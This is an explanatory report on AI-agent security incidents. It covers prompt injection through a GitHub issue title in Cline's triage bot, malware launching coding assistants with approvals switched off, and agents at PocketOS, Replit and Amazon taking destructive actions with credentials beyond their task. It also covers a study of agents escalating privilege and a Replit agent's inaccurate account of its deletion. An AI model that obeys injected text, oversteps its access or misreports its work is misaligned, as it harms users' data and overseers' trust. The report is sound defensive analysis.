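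Security researcher Adnan Khan reproduced the bot's settings in *Clinejection* (2026). They let Claude read and edit files, browse the web and run any shell command. Anthropic's software for running Claude in these jobs can restrict who starts it, but Cline had set it to accept everybody. Cline also copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so a stranger's text reached a model that could run commands, and no person saw the text first.

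Sorting issues required much less access than the bot had. The bot only had to read the issue, look at related code and post a reply. Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and a few GitHub commands. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) agrees that the task required neither a shell nor permission to edit files. Cline later accepted this, and its *Post-mortem* (2026) calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

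The developers had restricted the job's credentials more carefully. Its GitHub token could write to issues but not change the code, and the only other secret the job could access directly was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. A reviewer who checked only the credentials would probably have approved the bot.

Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command every time. The command installed a software package. Packages can run a script during installation, so Claude could not inspect the code before it ran. Newer models might well refuse more often, but an attacker can try a public bot as many times as they like.

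### From the sorting job to the release credentials

At this point an attacker controlled a temporary machine with little of value on it. The publishing credentials belonged to a different job, which released a test version of Cline every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, a store of downloaded files that jobs reuse to save time. At the time, any job running on a repository's main branch could write to that branch's cache, even if the developers had never set up caching. The nightly job loaded software from the cache and ran it with access to the publishing credentials, so an intruder in the sorting job could leave altered files there for the nightly job to load. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a stored entry, but Khan had a way to get old entries deleted and replaced. This became much easier after GitHub changed its deletion policy in November 2025.

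There was no boundary between a job that anyone could start and one that only Cline's developers were supposed to control. The nightly job didn't use a language model, but it was still a confused deputy because it had no way to verify who had written the cached files. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that GitHub neither signs nor verifies the contents of a cache.

The credentials were also too broad, because Cline's tokens for nightly test releases could publish the version that most people use. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two sites that distribute editor extensions, give a token control over everything a publisher has released, and Cline published both versions under one identity. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line tool.

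Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to Cline's own release process, but someone with the npm token could publish without going through that process.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received no substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

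The theft probably happened before Khan's article appeared. The tampered release came eight days after the article, which makes it look as though somebody read it and used it. Snyk, a commercial partner of Cline, writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after its disclosure, but the bot was gone by then.

Most of the evidence for this comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January, with instructions for Claude in the title. Khan had separately noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. Khan's own publicly available attack tool can cause failures of this kind.

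The attacker seems to have learned the method from Khan's tests. Khan had run them in a copy of Cline's repository and confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently", which left the privately reported method more exposed than it should have been. This doesn't excuse Cline, which had received the report almost four weeks before the issue appeared and later showed that it could remove the bot in half an hour.

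The evidence for this route is strong but circumstantial. No public log shows Claude following the instructions in the issue of 28 January, and the connection between the account that opened it and the person who published the altered package is inferred. Before the tampered release, Khan had described the bot only as the most obvious way in.

### The token that Cline didn't revoke

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones were no longer valid.

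This was wrong for npm, because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Cline, its staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, but the page listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Trying the exposed token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline says it now tests whether revoked credentials still work.

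At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, marked the altered one as deprecated at 11:30 and revoked the correct token. It says it had properly replaced the tokens for its editor extensions on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised releases of the extensions.

A safer publishing method, trusted publishing, already existed. It has a release job prove its identity to npm each time, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Accounts differ on whether Cline was using it before the attack. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used it, while Cline lists it among the changes made after the attack. Cline may have enabled it without disabling publication by token. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told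 The Hacker News (2026) that maintainers should disable publication by token once they have trusted publishing.

### What the altered package did

OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, reports that the program itself was identical to the previous release. The attacker had added a script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run commands and use files on its owner's computer.

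The usual figure of about 4,000 affected installations comes from Likhith of StepSecurity, which monitors npm. The figure counts downloads, and the number of people who ended up with OpenClaw is probably lower, because automated build machines also download packages and one user may download the same package several times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

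The tampered release caused no known damage beyond the unwanted installation. Cline says nobody accessed or stole user data, and the comparison of the package's files supports this fairly well, since the added script only ran that installation.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous OpenClaw was here. Likhith describes it as a valuable foothold for an attacker because it runs a background service that can execute commands and keeps running after a restart. But Plate found that the altered package neither installed nor started that service. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions released before 29 January, but the script requested the latest version, which by mid-February should have included the fix.

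The advisory's low severity rating reasonably describes what happened to users but understates the access the attacker had. The same script could have installed a program that stole passwords. A token for the editor extension would have been worse, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installs and many editors update extensions automatically.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, which would explain the harmless payload. The same account had tried a different attack the day before on a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for people to test. But installing software on strangers' computers with a stolen token, almost three weeks after the apparent break-in, goes well beyond normal security research.

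### Closing the route between jobs

Cline abandoned the bot and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It says any future issue-sorting bot will have read-only access and no shell.

Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job running on any project's main branch can't write to that branch's cache if an outsider could have started the job. The rule covers jobs started by a new issue, so it would have stopped an intruder in Cline's sorting job from planting files for the nightly job. Some projects lose a little speed, which maintainers can recover by having a trusted job fill the cache.

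Other changes affect the later steps. GitHub (2026) describes an npm option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, which would have stopped a thief who had only the token. It also announced that npm version 12 would disable installation scripts by default. This default would have kept OpenClaw off most users' machines but protected Cline's bot less, because a model with a shell can run a hostile command in other ways.

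### How GitHub already treated Dependabot

GitHub had faced a similar problem years earlier with Dependabot, its service that opens pull requests to update a project's third-party packages. One of those updates might be malicious.

From 1 March 2021, GitHub treated jobs triggered by Dependabot as if an outsider had proposed the change, giving them a read-only token and none of the repository's secrets. GitHub (2021) explained that this would stop a compromised package from capturing secrets. The restrictions broke jobs that needed to write to the repository, and users complained. That October, GitHub let maintainers grant more access to particular jobs but kept the restrictions as the default. In December, it extended them to more kinds of trigger.

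The arrangement is still in place. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* explains that Dependabot's jobs have their own set of secrets. A job keeps its original low privileges even if someone with more privileges reruns it, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting for an administrator to do so.

When Cline added its bot, GitHub had already been running an automated contributor for almost five years on the assumption that its input might be hostile. Maintainers sometimes found this annoying, but they could work with it.

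GitHub took a different approach with its own AI contributor, a Copilot agent released in May 2025 that could be assigned an issue and would write the code. Khan contrasts the two designs in *Copilot or Coconspirator*. Jobs triggered by Copilot ran with full privileges, and GitHub relied on a maintainer to approve each one. Khan found that an outsider could get Copilot to write a new job, then start it from their own account without approval. GitHub fixed this flaw within days of the report, but took until July to fix a related one that let an attacker change an issue after the maintainer had read it.

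Dependabot's restrictions on tokens and secrets would not have been enough to protect Cline. The sorting job already had a token that couldn't change code, and it had no publishing secrets, but it also needed a separate cache. GitHub separated the caches of jobs triggered by ordinary pull requests. New issues triggered Cline's job on the main branch, where GitHub didn't apply that separation until June 2026.

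Restricting who can start a bot also helps, but that check can fail. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw in the Anthropic software that Cline had used. An attacker with a fake bot account could get past the software's permission check, then use prompt injection to steal credentials that gave write access to the repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days.

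### The same break-in without a model

In August 2025, attackers used a similar method, though without a language model, to steal an npm token from the makers of Nx, a build tool with about six million weekly installs. An automated job inserted the title of each pull request into a shell command, so commands hidden in a title would run. Like Cline, the Nx team believed it had dealt with the problem before the attack. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) recounts that the team removed the faulty job a day after a public warning, but that copies remained on older branches and an attacker used one two days later.

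The Nx job had an ordinary programming error, and handling the title as plain text would have fixed it. Prompt injection has no such fix, so Cline's developers could only limit what the bot was able to do after reading a title.

The attackers' Nx packages also tried to use victims' own coding assistants, such as Claude and Gemini. The Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), confirms this and reports that the packages searched computers for sensitive data and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. Snyk found that the packages started the assistants with approval prompts switched off. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that thousands of developer credentials were lost, though the malware could also collect data without an assistant. In February 2026 somebody added similar code to the VS Code extension for Trivy, a security scanner. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*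 (2026) confirms that version 1.8.12 contained code meant to make a local coding agent collect and send out sensitive information, and GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists version 1.8.13 as well. The assistants ran in "highly permissive modes", according to a summary of *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* (van der Zee and Burckhardt, 2026). In both incidents the malware already had the user's access, so the assistants gave it no new permissions, but they did give it a ready-made way to search for secrets with a program the victim had installed and trusted. Approval prompts could not help, because the malware chose the settings when it started the assistant.

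## Agents that misused broad access without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into a problem during routine work, found a powerful credential and used it. No outsider is known to have planted instructions for it or tampered with its settings. The year before, an agent at Replit had deleted a customer's live data. Press reports describe related incidents at Amazon and Meta.

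### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using the coding assistant Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, which hosts software and databases for other companies.

Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the system that should be separate from the one customers use. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is roughly a disk in Railway's data centre. It needed a Railway token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent a single request with it, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live production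 database, in nine seconds by Crane's count.

It is unclear how a staging job deleted production data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the storage was tied to the live database, which could mean that staging and production shared a volume or that the agent picked the wrong one. Neither Crane nor Railway explains this. If staging and production shared a volume, PocketOS's own setup had removed much of the protection that staging is supposed to give.

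The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's own standing instructions apparently prohibited destructive commands. Both were only instructions to the model, so neither could block the request. Crane was watching the agent at the time, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent's Confession After Deleting a Firm's Entire Database* (2026), but nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a mistake and stop it.

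An approval prompt might have given Crane that time. Cursor offers several approval settings, including one that runs every tool call automatically, and PocketOS's choice isn't publicly known. A commenter on Hacker News recalled Crane writing that the agent was in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stay read-only until the user approves. If so, Cursor's failure was more serious, but one commenter's recollection is weak evidence. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, according to its report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Cursor doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the incident.

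### What the token covered

Crane complains that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that every one is "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway disagrees, and in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists several kinds of token. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it, such as staging. Outside apps can also request specific permissions through a Railway login. The agent found an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

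Both sides seem partly right. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but its workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that they limit what it can do there. Crane needed a token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to the production environment could probably have deleted the production volume. A token restricted to staging would have been safe, but it could not have managed those domains. Railway lacked a token that could only change domains.

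A sandbox might have stopped the request despite the broad token. According to Cursor's current documentation, a command that needs full network access cannot run inside the product's sandbox. It is also not publicly known whether PocketOS had a sandbox switched on.

### The missing delay

Railway's dashboard already protected customers from this kind of mistake by waiting 48 hours before deleting a volume and letting them undo the deletion. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once.

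Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. Railway had documented this behaviour and its staff knew about it, although "legacy" may suggest that the gap had been overlooked. In a help forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer described deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation. The customer described the error as their own and mentioned no agent, so Railway had reason to add the delay even without considering agents.

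Crane believed that the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted them. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept offsite copies for disaster recovery, and Cooper says it restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

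The deletion apparently caused little or no permanent data loss, and the documented harm is a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers. Several widely read accounts make the harm seem worse because they rely on Crane's first post. It is still fair to blame Railway for part of the disruption, since more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

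Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, and it delays the deletion of backups. However, in another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply to the deletion of a whole volume. An agent that can log in to a database can therefore still empty it without triggering the delay.

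### Confirmation, delay or a narrower token

Crane's first demand was that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. Several Hacker News commenters thought the fault was instead the token's privilege. One argued that the agent would have answered yes if the interface had asked whether the caller was sure, and that if deletion had taken two requests instead of one, the agent would have looked up the second and sent it.

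The objection applies to a confirmation that the agent itself can answer, but not to a message sent to somebody's phone. ServiceNow's approval prompt failed against an impostor in the first way. Other commenters saw a practical problem with phone confirmation, because companies use these interfaces so that software can delete things without a person present. One suggested a compromise that Amazon's cloud uses on some services, where an owner can mark a resource as protected and software has to remove the mark in a separate request before deleting it. An agent with a broad enough token could remove the mark too, so this mainly prevents accidents in which the software never meant to delete that particular resource.

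Delaying deletion is probably the best of these safeguards for protecting data, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the mistake or reading a prompt properly. PocketOS would still have been down without its database until someone undid the deletion. A narrower token would have prevented both the data loss and the outage, but only if whoever created the token had known to limit its access.

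### Replit's shared database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from customers' descriptions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app around a database of business executives. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. As at PocketOS, these limits existed only as text, and the agent still had permission to change the data.

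Lemkin's agent had permission to erase live customer data because Replit gave each app one database for both development and live data, as the company acknowledged in a post listed by PulseAugur. An agent that builds an app has to be able to alter and sometimes erase test data, and here the same permission covered the real data. The PocketOS agent went looking for a credential outside its task, whereas Lemkin's agent already had all the access it used. Replit's design made that access too broad for any customer with live data, however carefully the customer wrote instructions.

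Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The data was recovered, manually by Lemkin according to Fortune (2025), or by Replit according to Fast Company. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the deletion as having no rollback, which seems to be wrong.

Replit's main fix was to give each app separate development and production databases, which it introduced first as a test feature for new apps. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions of a project and added a planning mode, in which customers can discuss changes with the agent before the agent makes them. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* adds that the agent had become better at consulting documentation before answering.

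By 2026, according to Replit's documentation, the agent viewed live data for most apps through a read-only copy of the production database. This is the strongest of the repairs, because a mistaken command to change or delete data fails on a read-only copy regardless of what the model has concluded about the freeze. The agent can still write code that damages live data once the customer publishes it, but the customer has a chance to test the code first.

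### The agents' explanations

In both cases the user asked the agent why it had done this, and news reports gave the answers a lot of attention. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this answer as the agent "on the record". Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked".

These answers are poor evidence of motive. A model generates an explanation as it does any other text, from its training and the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained angry messages from the user, a list of rules and a record of a deleted database, so an apology listing the broken rules was likely, whatever had led to the original tool call. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that models tend to produce text that appeases the user.

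Some of what Replit's agent wrote was also false or doubtful. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he got the data back, and Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, described rollbacks as covering database changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days (the contacts may have taken longer to collect). Its error about the rollback is reason to doubt its statement that it panicked.

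The explanations are useful when someone can check them. The agent at PocketOS quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirmed that it matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, which supports the claim that the rule was in place. A log of the tool calls and any reasoning the model produced before the deletion would be better evidence of how it happened, but neither company has published one.

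### The interruption at Amazon

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had contributed to an interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate its working environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected a service that customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one region.

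Amazon replied that the cause was human error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the event very limited and added safeguards, including a requirement that a second person review access to production systems.

The two accounts mostly fit together. Amazon describes the check that failed, which was the scope of the engineer's access, and the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did with that access. Amazon is right that a properly limited role would have prevented the deletion, but the agent may also have made a difference. Excess access is more dangerous when a program will use any part of it that seems to finish the job. An engineer with the same permissions might have gone for years without deleting a live environment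 to fix a problem.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has published no logs. It is therefore unclear how specific the engineers' instructions were or whether anyone approved the deletion. No public evidence links the interruption to the separate flaws that let Kiro edit its own configuration.

### Bad advice at Meta

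The Information reported that in March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer to the forum without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong, and when the employee followed it, company and user data became available for about two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The incident often appears in lists of agents that went out of control, but the agent only posted the advice, and the data was exposed when the employee acted on it.

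The agent overstepped by posting to the forum without approval, which was a small misuse of its access. The employee exposed the data using their own permissions, and the agent's credentials may not have covered that data at all. Narrowing the agent's credentials would therefore not have prevented the exposure, whereas a narrower credential would have prevented the loss at PocketOS or Replit.

A review of the employee's change or an automatic test of who could read the data afterwards might have caught the problem. Either check would work equally well if the bad advice came from a person or an old manual. An approval prompt before the agent posted its answer would have helped only if the colleague had recognised that it was wrong.

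### A study of unnecessary privilege

Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, June 2026). They wrote 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task alone. Two language models checked that each tool was sufficient, and then human reviewers discarded tasks where a weaker tool was not sufficient or the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

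In one task, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The weaker tools submit the enrolment through the adviser, the registrar or the course website. One of the stronger tools forces the entry into the records regardless of the university's rules. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the adviser's tool, it got a message saying the service was temporarily unavailable and to try again, and it switched to the tool that forces the entry.

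The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried lower-privilege one. The researchers also counted how many lower-privilege tools it had tried first. Six of the eleven models had rates above 30%. The small open models had the highest rates, with 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate was just under 3% in the breakdown by type of risk. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or skip a safety check than to extend an action to people or systems outside the task.

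GPT-5.2 chose higher-privilege tools much more often after weaker tools returned errors. It chose one as its first move in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures erode an agent's "confidence" in the weaker tools. The counts don't establish that, since a model might equally treat any error as a reason to try the next tool on the list.

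The test also made the weaker tools unusually unreliable. Each one failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, while the stronger tools never failed. An agent that moved from one weaker tool to the next would get only errors until it retried one or picked a stronger tool. The standard instructions told the agent that it could retry or try other tools after a failure, and didn't mention privilege. Real services fail less predictably, so the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a deployed agent would pick a stronger tool.

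### What reduced it

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much less likely to cause harm on a separate test, but the rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This makes sense because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address how much privilege it uses for a harmless one, such as enrolling a student.

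The researchers told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. These instructions lowered the rates somewhat, but less so once tools began to fail. PocketOS's written rules were presumably also least effective when the agent ran into the credential problem.

Training aimed at privilege itself did better. The researchers showed three small Qwen models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with the weaker tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the lowest rate among the three was 18.9%, with little loss on tests of general ability. However, the practice tasks and the test shared a pattern of errors in which a second attempt always works. The models may have learned partly that retrying works in this simulation, and the researchers didn't test them on real services.

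### How far the study fits the incidents

The PocketOS deletion resembles the study's main finding: when a credential problem stopped the agent, it used more powerful access. An example Anthropic gives from Claude Code is even closer. A deployment command failed a check, and the agent retried it with the check switched off. The auto mode classifier blocks such a retry.

But the study doesn't explain what happened at PocketOS. The agents in the study chose from a short list of tools they were given, whereas Cursor's agent searched the files for a token that nobody had offered it. The errors in the study went away on a second attempt, but the mismatched credential at PocketOS may not have. The assigned job also didn't call for deleting anything, so deleting the volume wasn't a more powerful way to do it. The agent could have deleted the volume because it was mistaken about which data the volume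 held, without having any general preference for powerful tools.

Yang and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.6, but its closest relative in the study, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, had the lowest rate of the eleven models tested. On that evidence, the PocketOS deletion was unlikely for this kind of model, but people run so many sessions each day that such a deletion could still be expected somewhere.

The study fits the other cases less well. Lemkin's agent could not have chosen a lesser database permission, since Replit had provided only one database. At Amazon, it isn't known whether Kiro had a less drastic option or had met an error. The Meta exposure came from a person's access, so the study doesn't cover it. Later cases in which models broke into real systems during security tests are also a poor match, because those agents had been told to attack something.

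In the study, the simplest fix would have been to remove the three powerful tools, because the weaker ones were always enough. Developers usually can't be so sure in advance which tools a task will need. But PocketOS could reasonably have decided that a routine job in staging didn't need a token that controlled its whole Railway account, and Replit could have decided that an app under a code freeze didn't need write access to the live database.

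## Agent-building platforms where a small permission led to larger ones

The agents at PocketOS and Replit used access that somebody had left available to them. On platforms where companies build their own agents, a person can also gain an agent's access by changing or creating the agent. In 2026, security firms reported flaws of roughly this kind in products from Google, OpenAI and AWS. The firms that reported them all sell security products, and no victims are publicly known.

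### Editing an agent and acting as it

An agent-building platform has two sets of permissions. One determines who may change an agent's instructions, tools or code. The other determines what the agent can do, such as read customer records, send email or make payments.

Suppose the online shop lets a junior employee edit its support assistant. The employee can't issue refunds, but the assistant can. If the employee can add instructions or code to the assistant, they can have it send them a refund, even though nobody gave them permission to issue one. They have more control over the deputy than the user of Hardy's compiler, who could only choose a file name. They can rewrite the assistant and may be able to delete its checks.

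Some platforms limit this by running an agent with the permissions of whoever starts it, as ServiceNow did with its example agent. Others give the agent its own access and control who can assign that access. AWS does this with roles, which are sets of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, a developer who creates an agent needs a separate permission to give it a particular role. This should stop developers from building agents more powerful than their managers intended.

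A developer who can run commands on an existing agent's machine gets the agent's role without needing that permission. AgentCore has a separate permission for running these commands, which have full control of the machine and bypass the model and the safeguards around it. AWS recommends withholding this permission from anyone who doesn't need it, but its ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes it. BeyondTrust calls this a path to privilege escalation. Running commands this way is a documented feature, so the remedy is to grant the permission to fewer people.

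### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Dialogflow CX is Google Cloud's platform for customer service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers write "playbooks" that describe how a conversation should go. Playbooks can contain code blocks, which are short Python programs that process a customer's message or contact another system. A company can grant permission to edit a single agent's playbooks, so a contractor could work on the returns chatbot without touching the one for insurance claims.

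*Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026), by Daniel Reyhanian of the security firm Varonis, showed that permission to edit one agent could give control of others. Google ran agents' code blocks on Cloud Run, its service for hosting programs. All agents that used code blocks in the same project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's resources, shared one Cloud Run environment. Code from any of them could change files there, including the program that ran all their code blocks.

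The researchers used one agent's code block to replace the program that handled code blocks for every agent in the project. Their version could read whole conversations and display any text as if the chatbot had written it. An attacker could have used this to ask customers to log in again and collect their passwords.

Google had not put a sandbox around each agent or protected the shared program from being overwritten. Varonis tested only within its own Google Cloud environment, and the tests provide no evidence that one customer could reach another's agents.

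Google intended anyone with the edit permission to be able to run Python code, so they could already interfere with the agent they were editing. The flaw let them interfere with the other agents too. This would matter little at a company where the same few developers edit every chatbot, but a lot at one that relied on the permission to keep contractors or departments apart. Varonis correctly wrote that any organisation using these code blocks was potentially at risk, but an attack required a dishonest editor or an editor's stolen account.

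Varonis also found that code in the same environment could contact the internet even when a customer had set up Google's controls to stop data from leaving. This gave a thief an easy way to send out stolen conversations. The code could also obtain a credential for an account that Google managed, but that account had few permissions, so the credential was of little use at the time.

The attacker's code in Dialogflow ran outside the language model, so the attack did not involve fooling the model, and a more cautious model would not have stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts the attack with flaws such as ForcedLeak, in which instructions hidden in a web form led Salesforce's agent to disclose customer data.

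Google had repaired related flaws in Dialogflow CX before. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw involving webhooks, which agents use to contact other systems. Developers who could edit an agent's webhooks could make one use the platform's own credential and so gain access across the project. Google fixed this in February 2025. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), a missing authorisation check on importing playbooks could let users with certain roles take over a whole project. Google patched that on 15 March 2026, which doesn't match the dates Varonis gives, so it was probably separate from the flaw Varonis reported. Three such repairs in less than a year and a half suggest that Google had trouble preventing people with permissions on an agent from gaining access to the whole project.

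Varonis reported its finding in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished fixing the flaw in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson said the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers didn't need to do anything. Varonis also knew of no attacks, but wrote that both companies recommended checking past playbook changes for anything suspicious.

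Those checks may not reveal much, because an attacker could restore the original code block afterwards and the customer's logs didn't record the change to the shared program. Google ran the environment and may have better records, but it didn't explain in its statement how it looked for victims. Varonis has an interest in stressing how hard the attack was to detect, since it sells monitoring software and recommends that kind of product at the end of its article.

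### A link that built an agent in ChatGPT

The attacker in Dialogflow needed permission to edit an agent, whereas in ChatGPT an outsider could get an agent built by sending an employee a link.

OpenAI's workspace agents work with a company's Outlook, Slack, Google Drive and similar accounts, and can run on a schedule. An employee describes the agent they want to a conversational AI builder, which sets it up. The employee normally reviews the result, chooses which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

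Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, found that a link to the builder could carry an instruction. When a logged-in employee clicked the link, the builder carried out the instruction immediately instead of leaving it in the text box for the employee to read. In the test, that one click made the builder create an agent, attach accounts the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, switch off approval for Outlook actions and publish the agent. The builder also scheduled the agent to check the inbox every five minutes for further instructions, so the attacker could direct it by email.

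No consent screen appeared because the employee had already given ChatGPT access to those accounts for their own use. The attack worked only if the employee had connected at least one such account and had access to workspace agents.

Zenity Labs compares this to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a link or web page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request the person never intended. The website can tell from the login whose browser sent the request, but not whether that person meant to send it. Websites usually defend against this by accepting such requests only from their own pages, but that probably wouldn't have helped here because the link opened ChatGPT's own page, which then submitted the instruction. The builder needed to wait for the employee to read and confirm the instruction.

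The builder also let the same instruction change the approval settings, which by default made an agent ask before actions such as sending an email. If changing them had required the employee to use a separate control, the new agent could perhaps still have read the inbox, but it would have needed approval to send anything out. Rehberger found the same fault in Copilot, except that here the builder removed the approval prompts from an agent it was creating. The builder's preview mode offered no protection, because it ran the agent on the employee's real accounts with the new settings.

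Requiring a user to click before an instruction is sent would not be enough if the user couldn't see the whole instruction. *What Claude and OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Reveal About AI Agents* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that the security firm Oasis discovered. A search advertisement led to a chat with a prefilled message, part of which was invisible. Claude received the whole message, searched the user's past conversations and sent sensitive information to the attacker.

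OpenAI received Zenity's report on 4 June 2026 and fixed the flaw on 8 June. Google took seven months, but removing a feature from a link is presumably much easier than separating agents that share an environment. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instruction, and that there was no evidence of abuse. It is unclear whether the builder can still switch off approvals when instructed to, though that is less dangerous now that the instruction should come from the employee.

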